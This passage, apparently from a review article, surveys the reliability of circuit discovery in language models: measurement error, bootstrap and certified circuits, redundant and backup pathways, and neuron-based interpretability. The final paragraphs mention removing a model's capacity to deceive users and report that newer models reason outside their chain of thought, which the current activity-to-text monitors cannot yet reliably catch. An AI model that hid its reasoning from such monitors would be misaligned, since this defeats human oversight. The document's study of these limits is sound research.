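The researchers compare each circuit's accuracy on the two kinds of prompt (along the rows). Each circuit keeps about 97% of its accuracy on the other kind, which suggests one mechanism. Rai and colleagues would instead compare the two circuits on the same kind of prompt (down the columns). On long prompts, the short-prompt circuit scores 12 points lower than the long-prompt circuit, while on short prompts the long-prompt circuit scores higher than the short-prompt circuit. By that standard, transfer succeeds in only one direction, so the same numbers can also support the view that the mechanisms differ.

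A transfer test is most informative when the circuits are about the same size, the evaluation is edge-level, and each circuit is compared with the one found on the test prompts. If both circuits perform as well as the ones they are compared with, the structural differences between them probably don't matter. If both perform much worse, they lack something that the model uses on the other prompts.

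A circuit can transfer perfectly between prompts even if its connections carry different information in each, because the test lets each connection carry whatever the model normally sends along it. An interchange intervention can reveal the difference if it takes place early enough. In the indirect-object task, for example, researchers could take two prompts with opposite name orders and swap the signals that direct attention from the last token. The attention head should still attend to the right name if both orders use the same mechanism, but to the wrong one if the signals mean "first name" in one order and "second name" in the other.

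## How much of the instability comes from the measurement

Researchers estimate a circuit from a limited set of prompts, usually with approximate scores and always with a cut-off that they choose. Two estimates can therefore differ even when the model did the same thing both times. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) argues that researchers should report a circuit with a measure of its uncertainty, as they would any other estimate.

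On this view, some of the apparent effect of rewording a prompt is measurement error. If the circuits from two samples of prompts with the same wording overlap by 0.6, an overlap of 0.55 between circuits from two different wordings is little evidence that the wording matters.

### Where the error enters

Circuit discovery starts by scoring every connection on every prompt. Patching gives exact scores but is slow, so most researchers use EAP or EAP-IG, which estimate the scores from gradients and therefore add error.

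Researchers next average the scores over a sample of prompts to estimate the average over all prompts that count as examples of the task. Another sample would give a slightly different result. They then keep only the connections whose average exceeds a cut-off, so a tiny difference in score can determine whether a connection is included.

Suppose connections A and B have true average scores of 0.101 and 0.099, and the cut-off is 0.100. The correct circuit contains A but not B. If measurement error lowers A's score by 0.003 and raises B's by the same amount, the scores become 0.098 and 0.102, and the circuit contains B but not A. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.003, each connection lands on the wrong side of the cut-off 37% of the time, and both do in about one sample in seven. The two circuits would probably perform almost equally well,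 because A and B have nearly the same effect.

The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts. With four times as many prompts, the standard deviation falls to 0.0015, but each connection is still on the wrong side 25% of the time.

### Why the variation is not only noise

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much the scores vary before any approximation or averaging. They calculated exact scores for the connections in GPT-2 small on two tasks, the indirect-object task and completing a date range. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was typically about half its mean. With EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

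Approximation can explain the difference between these two figures, but not the variation in the exact scores. Repeating the exact calculation with the same prompt and the same corrupted partner gives the same number, so the connection must have a larger effect on some pairs of prompts than on others. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because a bigger sample would make the average more accurate but the effect would still vary between pairs.

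The exact variation can arise even if the model uses the same circuit on every prompt. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 on half the prompts and by 6 on the other half, and a connection always supplies a tenth of the lead. Its scores are 0.2 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If every connection supplies a fixed share of the lead, their ranking never changes. Wu and colleagues found a less uniform version of this effect in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. When the model's response was stronger, the most important connections accounted for most of the increase and the rest changed little.

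These figures can also be used to estimate how many prompts a precise circuit would need. With exact scores, a connection that averages 0.1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 across prompts. Reducing the error to 0.003, as in the invented example, would take about 280 prompts. Reducing it to 0.0005, so that A and B would usually fall on the right sides of the cut-off, would take about 10,000. If the standard deviation equalled the mean, as it roughly can with EAP, both prompt counts would be four times as large.

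### Resampling, paraphrasing and settings

Méloux and colleagues then ran the whole discovery procedure on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, none of which has reasoning training. To measure sampling error, they used bootstrap resampling. They created 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, so that each dataset leaves out some prompts and repeats others. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

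The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Circuit error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44 |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.79 | 30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15 |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did, which is the best evidence that measurement error can look like an effect of wording. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, so the two averages cover different tasks. A bootstrap sample also contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original dataset, which makes its averages less precise.

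They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Their own circuits were well below this on average. Circuits in the two Llama models were less stable than those in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference.

The circuits also depended on the choice of settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and type of patching. On the date task, one combination produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09 with the median circuit, although six of the seven circuits had errors of 19% to 20%. On the indirect-object task, the lowest overlap was 0.07. However, the circuits for this task had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so circuits that match the model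 better may not be as unstable.

A change of settings can also change what researchers are measuring. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each token, and the circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise. A connection that matters when the input changes slightly may not matter when it changes a lot, so the different circuits could each be correct for the amount of noise used.

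Faithfulness scores have the same problem. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor changes in how researchers disable the parts of the model outside a circuit can greatly alter the circuit's score. No two of the seven earlier studies it reviewed had used the same procedure.

Scores for single prompts can be especially misleading, because faithfulness is the circuit's response divided by the full model's response. If the full model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.05, faithfulness is 500%, even though the two differ by only 0.04. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from small denominators. A very poor score on one reworded prompt is therefore weak evidence that the circuit has failed.

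### More accurate scores

Wu and colleagues' conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP) reduces the error at the scoring step. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input in K equal steps between the corrupted prompt and the original. Let a₀, a₁, …, a_K be a connection's values along the way, and let g₀, g₁, …, g_(K−1) be the slopes at the start of each step, which measure how strongly the output responds to the connection. The two scores are then

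EAP-IG = (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_(K−1)) / K

CEAP = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_(K−1)(a_K − a_(K−1))

EAP-IG weights every slope equally, while CEAP weights each slope by how far the connection's value moved during that step. In the earlier example, where the value went from 2 to 5 and the slopes were −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1, EAP-IG gave −0.9. If the intermediate values are 2.3 and 2.6, CEAP gives −0.5 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 2.4 = −0.48. This score is closer to zero because most of the movement happened where the output was least sensitive. If the value had moved by 1 in each step, both methods would have given −0.9.

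Wu and colleagues prove that conductance, the CEAP score with infinitely small steps, ranks connections correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. Conductance adds up the changes in each branch's contribution, so the branch whose patching would change the output most always gets the largest score. EAP-IG's formula can rank the branches incorrectly.

The proof doesn't cover branches that interact, as they do when a later layer combines them nonlinearly. It also applies to a single pair of prompts, so it doesn't show that the sample represents the task.

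To measure CEAP's practical benefit, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits. They used two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, none of which had reasoning training, and analysed each sentence template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's in some cases and about as much in others, and the two methods' circuits were similarly faithful. The circuits CEAP found still differed between templates.

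### Guarantees against changes in the dataset

Other methods try to remove connections whose selection depends on the sample. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a filter that scores each connection on many bootstrap samples. It keeps a connection only if a confidence interval for its mean score lies entirely on one side of a threshold.

This filter is less strict than it appears. The spread of scores across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty due to the choice of prompts, but the formula divides that spread by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples. Suppose a connection has a mean score of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.003 across 100 bootstrap samples. The usual 95% interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.007, so even the sign is uncertain. The filter's interval runs from 0.0004 to 0.0016, so with a threshold of zero it would keep the connection.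 More bootstrap samples narrow the filter's interval without adding information about the task.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical guarantee instead. They delete each prompt with probability p, run an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify a connection as part of the circuit if the method selects it in more than a fraction τ of the subsamples, after allowing for estimation error. They certify it as outside the circuit if the method leaves it out equally consistently. Otherwise they abstain, and the final circuit omits the connection.

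The guarantee works because random deletion often removes whatever someone changed. If r prompts change, the chance that all of them are deleted is p^r, and in those cases the change has no effect. The share of subsamples that select a connection can therefore shift by at most 1 − p^r. A share above τ stays above one half as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ, so the largest number of changes covered is

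r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 by default for image models. With these settings, the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced example. With p = 0.99, it covers 59 such examples, but each subsample then keeps only about 1% of the data, so the dataset has to be large.

Within this limit, the formula ensures only that a majority of subsamples agree with the original decision, although Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged. Suppose the method selects a connection unless the subsample contains one unusual prompt. If someone adds that prompt to the dataset and p = 0.6, the method would still select the connection in the 60% of subsamples that leave the prompt out. That is a majority, but it is below the 95% needed for certification, so a new run would abstain.

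Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2 small with EAP-IG as the discovery method. At their highest accuracy, certified circuits for the indirect-object task contained 13% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG circuits, and both answered every prompt correctly. On the date task, the shares were 1% and 4%. On a harder version of the indirect-object task with shifted prompts, the certified circuit was about the same size as the ordinary one but more accurate, at 91% compared with 85%. The researchers chose the best settings for each language task, which may make the results look too favorable.

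They also repeated the search for circuits in image classifiers, using a different kind of data. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than uncertified ones, although both varied widely on one of the image sets.

The guarantee doesn't cover rewording a whole dataset. Adding "please" to each of 500 prompts counts as 500 replacements, far beyond a limit of 1 or even 59. The guarantee also assumes that the discovery method and its settings stay the same. A method that always selected the same irrelevant connections would pass, so stability under this test isn't evidence that a circuit is correct.

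### Pruning one attribution graph many times

The remaining source of error is the cut-off, which also affects attribution graphs. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) builds a graph once, prunes it with several combinations of node and edge thresholds, and keeps only the edges that survive every time. It scores the other edges by the share of combinations they survive.

If each pruning setting is stricter than the last, the edges that survive all of them are just those in the strictest version. Parekh therefore pairs strict node thresholds with lenient edge thresholds, and lenient node thresholds with strict edge thresholds. With nine such settings, the pruned versions of a graph had an average overlap of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B, neither of which has reasoning training. Each comparison used the same prompt, model and full graph, so pruning caused the whole difference. Comparisons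 between wordings should therefore use the same thresholds for every prompt.

The circuit of edges found under every setting was about 40 times smaller than the circuit of edges found under at least one setting, but it carried 81% of the full graph's total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. In a test on 20 prompts, Parekh patched the small circuit's nodes with activations from a prompt that had a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards that answer as patching every node found under at least one setting. Patching as many random nodes as there were in the small circuit moved it 20% as far.

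CIRCUS has no formal guarantee. Its scores depend on the chosen thresholds, and every version comes from the same graph, so a transcoder error would appear in all of them. An edge can also survive every setting on one prompt and disappear when someone rewords the prompt. Parekh tested only short factual prompts, so it isn't known whether the method would find a useful core in a long chain of thought.

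### Circuits after reinforcement learning

Most studies of measurement error use models trained only to predict text or follow instructions. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, examine models that went through reinforcement learning, though on a narrow task. They trained eight-layer transformers with 416 million parameters to write single-line proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For example, given that p and q are true, the model might have to prove "(p and q) or r". Four kinds of problem needed one basic proof step, and five needed a combination of basic steps.

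The models were trained first on correct proofs and then with reinforcement learning. Some were dense, and others had a fixed share of their weights set to zero. Sheng and Fu's main comparison used the same problems to find circuits in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero. Any difference between the circuits could therefore come from the models as well as the measurement.

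Sheng and Fu grouped connections by properties such as layer and type, then compared the ten highest-scoring groups. The average overlap was 0.163 on problems that both models solved and 0.142 on near misses. Random selection that favoured high-scoring groups gave 0.155 and 0.137, so the agreement was close to chance. Comparing the dense model with models at other levels of sparsity gave overlaps of 0.17 to 0.33 on solved problems, above the corresponding averages for random selection.

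Attention heads at first seemed much more stable. The July 2026 abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* listed the set of selected heads among the results that held up. The two models' top ten heads overlapped by 0.666 on solved problems and 0.554 on near misses. The October version showed that these overlaps depended on how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the software selected tied heads in the order it listed them. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, the overlaps fell to 0.028 and 0.027.

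This effect can be large. In a hypothetical case where 200 heads tie for ten places, breaking the ties in a fixed order selects the same ten heads in both models, for an overlap of 1. Two random selections would have 0.5 heads in common on average, for an overlap of about 0.03.

High overlap can also be uninformative when there are few candidates. When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on each model, the overlap between groups of connections was about 0.8 for both the dense and the sparse one. Random selection gave about 0.6 for the dense model but 0.75 to 0.77 for the sparse one, so most of the sparse model's apparent repeatability could come from chance. The ranking of the groups was more consistent than chance in both models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed with its Pythia circuits that low overlap between repeated extractions need not affect performance.

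The ranking of circuit sizes was more stable. Sheng and Fu compared models that had started reinforcement learning from three different supervised models. Repeating the extraction, or changing how the graph represented attention, did not alter which group of models had larger circuits on average. But the ranking did change with the cut-off for how closely a circuit had to match the full model. One group had the largest circuits under a very strict cut-off but came second under looser ones. A stable ranking also doesn't show that each extraction found the same components.

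Sheng and Fu also found components that belonged to the circuit for a combined problem but not to the circuits for its basic steps. In a sparse model that had been through reinforcement learning, disabling these components reduced accuracy on one kind of combined problem from 97.5% to 29.5%, while accuracy on the basic steps stayed at 100%. On another kind, accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 94%. In the other models they tested, including the dense one, disabling such components sometimes had no effect on combined problems. So an extracted circuit can contain components with a real and specific function even when it is uncertain exactly which components belong in it.

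These models are far from deployed reasoning models, since they write one line of proof with no chain of thought and learned only from artificial problems. Their accuracy also depends heavily on the prompt's layout. Models that solved 96% of problems in the usual format solved 3% when the goal came first and 0.5% when the irrelevant premises changed. Sheng and Fu did not extract circuits from these altered prompts, so their results concern the stability of the measurement, not whether circuits survive rewording.

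## Why one behaviour need not have one circuit

Behaviours and circuits need not match one to one, though researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour as if they did. A model may contain several sets of connections that are each enough to produce the same behaviour. A single set of components may also contribute to many behaviours, in which case a circuit can look stable only because the same components turn up for every prompt.

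### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose six connections contribute 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 to the right answer's lead, and the model gives this answer if the total is at least 8. The connections worth 5 and 4 are enough, because they add up to 9. The other four also add up to 9, so two circuits with no connections in common can each produce the behaviour.

Of the 64 possible subsets of the connections, 41 add up to at least 8. Looking for the smallest circuit doesn't narrow these to one, because the 5 can be paired with the 4 or with either of the 3s. No single connection is necessary either, since the total is still 13 without the 5, which is the largest.

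Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that language models are like this. They prove a theorem about an idealised transformer in which a circuit's effect on the output scores is the sum of its connections' individual contributions. The theorem also assumes that, on every prompt, the full model scores its chosen answer above every alternative by at least a margin γ. If keeping only a circuit changes every score by less than γ/2, the model still chooses the same answer. In the example, the full total of 18 is 10 above the threshold, and keeping either circuit alone lowers it by only 9.

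To show that different circuits can have nearly the same effect, Chen and colleagues count them. Consider all circuits with s connections. If no connection contributes more than B to any score, the circuit's total contribution to each score lies between −sB and sB. Chen and colleagues divide this range into intervals of width δ. With D scores to match (the number of prompts times the number of outputs), the number of possible combinations of intervals is at most

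K = (2sB/δ + 1)^D, with 2sB/δ rounded up

If there are more circuits than combinations, at least two circuits must share a combination, so their scores differ by at most δ. In the example, three connections can be chosen in 20 ways, but their totals can only be whole numbers from 6 to 12, so some choices must have the same total. The number of circuits grows very quickly with the size of the model, making such matches more likely. A further condition ensures that two of the matching circuits have few connections in common.

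### Whether the assumptions hold in real models

The counting argument shows that two circuits agree, but both could still be wrong. In the example, the 3 alone and the 2 and 1 together both total 3, and both fail. To show that the circuits also give correct answers, Chen and colleagues assume that each circuit's scores stay close to the full model's.

The condition for low overlap is also hard to meet, because K must be less than about 1/p, where p is the chance that two random circuits of the chosen size overlap by more than the target. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections in the graph that Chen and colleagues searched. For circuits of 1,000 connections and a target overlap of 5%, 1/p is about 10²². Even if no connection can change a score by more than δ, K is 2,001^D, which exceeds this limit when D reaches 7, so the theorem would guarantee a pair of low-overlap circuits for at most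 six prompts with one score each. Such pairs may still exist for more prompts, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Real models also differ from Chen and colleagues' idealised one, which leaves out the normalisation layers. These layers rescale activations, so in a real model deleting one connection changes the effect of others. The assumption that contributions add up is most plausible for small changes, but the circuits in their experiments omit about 97% of the model's connections. Many connections also work in series, so if a circuit cuts off a head's input, the head's output no longer carries the same information. The theorem therefore gives a reason why a behaviour might have several circuits, but the evidence for this in real models has to come from the experiments.

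### Searching for circuits with little overlap

Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2 small, which has no reasoning training. They looked for circuits they call sheaves, which can do a task while every other connection is set to zero. This is a stricter test than patching those connections. They used gradient descent to learn which connections to keep, then repeated the search with a penalty for choosing the same connections.

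On the indirect-object task, this produced two sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both answered every prompt correctly, but they shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other tasks, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies of 91% to 100%. Two random circuits the size of the indirect-object sheaves would share about 46 connections, roughly half as many as these did, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlaps as close to chance.

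The few shared connections may also be the most important ones. Chen and colleagues found 20 sheaves for the indirect-object task. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one sheaf, 11 appeared in all 20. Each sheaf had about 930 connections, and if these had been chosen at random, even one connection would almost never appear in all 20. Those 11 connections alone were enough for over 90% accuracy. The sheaves therefore had a common core, which is easy to miss because it makes up only 0.15% of the connections.

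Three of the 11 connections reached 86.7% accuracy on their own. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. Deleting any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that no component is indispensable. But deleting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names.

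When Chen and colleagues excluded all three connections, they could not find a sheaf with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They did find accurate sheaves without these connections when they searched separately for each order of the two names. Whether the task has an essential core therefore depends on whether both name orders count as one task. This choice also affected the circuits Franco and colleagues found.

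Other search methods gave different circuits too. One of them, ACDC, tests attention heads within a layer in an arbitrary order. When Chen and colleagues changed only this order, the resulting circuits averaged 353 connections, and only 174 connections appeared in every circuit. Redundancy would produce this result, because the order determines which of two interchangeable connections ACDC keeps.

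The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used another method, edge pruning, with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the circuits only had to do the indirect-object task, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues suggest that the broader objective keeps connections unrelated to the task. It may also rule out circuits that reach the right answer differently from the full model.

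This leaves open how many mechanisms the model has. In the invented example, all six connections are active on every run, and the model adds up their contributions. One could describe this as either two mechanisms, each sufficient on its own, or one mechanism with six parts. Chen and colleagues favour a distributed view, in which many partly redundant circuits contribute to the same behaviour.

### Backup pathways

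Some redundancy appears only after a component stops working. Suppose head A contributes 4 and head B contributes nothing, but B contributes 3 if A is removed. Removing A then lowers the total by only 1, so A seems unimportant. An attribution graph would show A's full contribution of 4 and leave B out. Both results are correct, but they differ because the graph is computed on the intact model, and B compensates only when A is removed.

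Chen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models compensated for disabled components. In GPT-2 small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found "backup name-mover heads", which become active when researchers disable the heads that normally copy the right name. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) called similar compensation the "hydra effect". Chen and colleagues say their sheaves differ because they are already active in the intact model. But they tested each sheaf with most of the model switched off, which doesn't show how much the intact model relies on it.

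Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports a redundant pathway for the indirect-object task in Pythia 1B, which has no reasoning training. The model normally chose the right name as its next token 90% of the time. Disabling heads that attend to the repeated name lowered this by 33 percentage points, while disabling heads that attend to the right name raised it by 7. Disabling both groups lowered it by 53 points and left the model slightly preferring the wrong name. The heads that attend to the right name seem to act as a backup, mattering mainly when the others are disabled.

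Xu concludes that these later heads form a redundant pathway that can drive the prediction by itself. But disabling a group of earlier heads, which attend to the previous token, lowered accuracy by 82 points. If the later heads could do the task alone, accuracy should have fallen much less. The later heads may instead depend on the earlier ones, in which case both groups are parts of a single pathway.

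Xu also compared Pythia with two other models of similar size that had no reasoning training. Disabling the heads that attend to the repeated name reduced accuracy most in OLMo 1B, while disabling the heads that attend to the right name reduced it most in OLMoE 1B-7B. Models that behave alike can therefore rely on different kinds of heads, so a circuit found in a small conventional model may not carry over to a reasoning model.

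### Rival explanations in toy networks

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this for networks trained on logic functions in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

For example, suppose a network has to compute whether exactly one of two statements, A and B, is true. It could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check for A without B, then for B without A. The two procedures always give the same answer, so researchers have to examine the intermediate steps to tell them apart. Even then, more than one description may fit those steps.

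Chen and colleagues point out that these networks and tasks are much simpler than a language model. A larger model probably allows more rival explanations, but nobody can list them all, so researchers can only compare the ones they think of.

### One circuit for many behaviours

A circuit that contributes to many tasks reveals little about how the model does any one of them. To check for such circuits, Li and Subramani measured whether disabling a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task more than disabling the circuits for other tasks. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about colours and two sets of science questions. Only one of their five models, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length, and it had to answer in a single token like the others.

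A prompt's circuit is the 10% of the model's units that score highest on that prompt. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in the circuits of at least half its prompts. In the table, consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the extra accuracy, in percentage points, that a task loses when its own circuit is disabled rather than another task's. RelP is an alternative to EAP-IG that replaces the gradient with another signal.

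| Unit | Scoring method | Consistency (%) | Specificity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent but not specific, while circuits made of neurons were specific but not consistent. Suppose, for example, that addition uses 20 neurons in an MLP and the indirect-object task uses 20 others. The two tasks then have the same circuit if the units are whole MLPs, but their circuits have nothing in common if the units are neurons.

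The size of the units may account for much of the consistency. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLPs, so a circuit with 10% of them has 23 units. Almost all the units in the circuits found with EAP-IG were MLPs, and the model has just 26 MLPs. Any two sets of 23 MLPs would share at least 20, regardless of the tasks. High overlap between the circuits for two wordings would therefore be weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

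In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words in every task. Li and Subramani suggest that such units perform general functions that many tasks need. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit were also used in a task about coloured objects. Researchers have interpreted such overlap as a sign of a shared algorithm, but Li and Subramani found high overlap even between addition and science questions.

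They also disabled only the units that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, this hurt other tasks as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception: disabling its units removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So circuits made of large units can have some parts specific to a task, although most circuits in the study did not.

The specificity figure for neurons is also limited, because it covers only the small part of each prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. On the indirect-object task, disabling the neuron circuit did not affect accuracy.

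Li and Subramani found that sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. If the transcoder features that make up attribution graphs behave the same way, two graphs for the same task will often share few features, even when the wording doesn't change.

### The case for neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons often respond to unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so packs several into each one. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable.

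In Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that can reason at length. It sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these groups increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one dominant role.

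Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons from experiments. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the alternative was random text, which made the test fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

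Neurons are part of the original model, so a graph made of them needs no transcoder. It therefore has no reconstruction errors and doesn't depend on which transcoder researchers trained. The graph could still be very large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the increase in prediction error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold.

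Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training. One neuron contributed "John" in two prompts with little in common, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time.

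They also found that a model usually recalls a fact through several paths. Making the model get the fact wrong typically required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. This suggests that researchers could compare prompts whose neuron circuits barely overlap by grouping neurons according to what they contribute, much as they group features into supernodes, and checking whether the same groups appear in each circuit. The results would depend on the grouping, so researchers would have to choose the groups before comparing the prompts.

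### A graph as a tested hypothesis

Having many sufficient circuits is less of a problem for attribution graphs than for circuit discovery. Once researchers have chosen a prompt, an output and a transcoder, every edge has one value, so there is only one unpruned graph. In the example with six connections, this graph would include all six. Keeping 80% of the influence would leave the 5, the 4 and both 3s, which contribute 15 of the 18. Researchers don't have to choose arbitrarily between the two largest connections and the other four, although a different transcoder or threshold could give a different graph.

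A graph can also be useful without being the only correct description. Researchers predicted from the Dallas graph that replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones would change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. If the model had only memorised that "Austin" follows a sentence like this, the swap should not have produced "Sacramento". The experiment is evidence against memorisation as the whole explanation, even if another set of features would have allowed the same swap. Chen and colleagues accept that the circuits researchers find are meaningful and have real effects, but reject the idea that each is the only mechanism for its task.

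Even a plausible graph needs a test that it could fail. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a similar problem in a 2009 experiment, in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain. Standard statistical methods found activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

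Some claims do require knowing every route. In the invented example, removing the 5 and the 4 disables one complete circuit, but the other connections still total 9 and the model gives the same answer. Someone who wants to show that a reasoning model can no longer hesitate, or no longer deceive its users, therefore needs evidence that no circuit besides the one they identified can produce the behaviour. When Hu and colleagues removed the hesitation features, "wait" became much less frequent but did not disappear, so other routes may remain.

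Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, long aimed for a complete account of how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that this had proved difficult and that the team was prioritising work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it in their chain of thought. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. The team has found it more tractable to translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors that do this, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.
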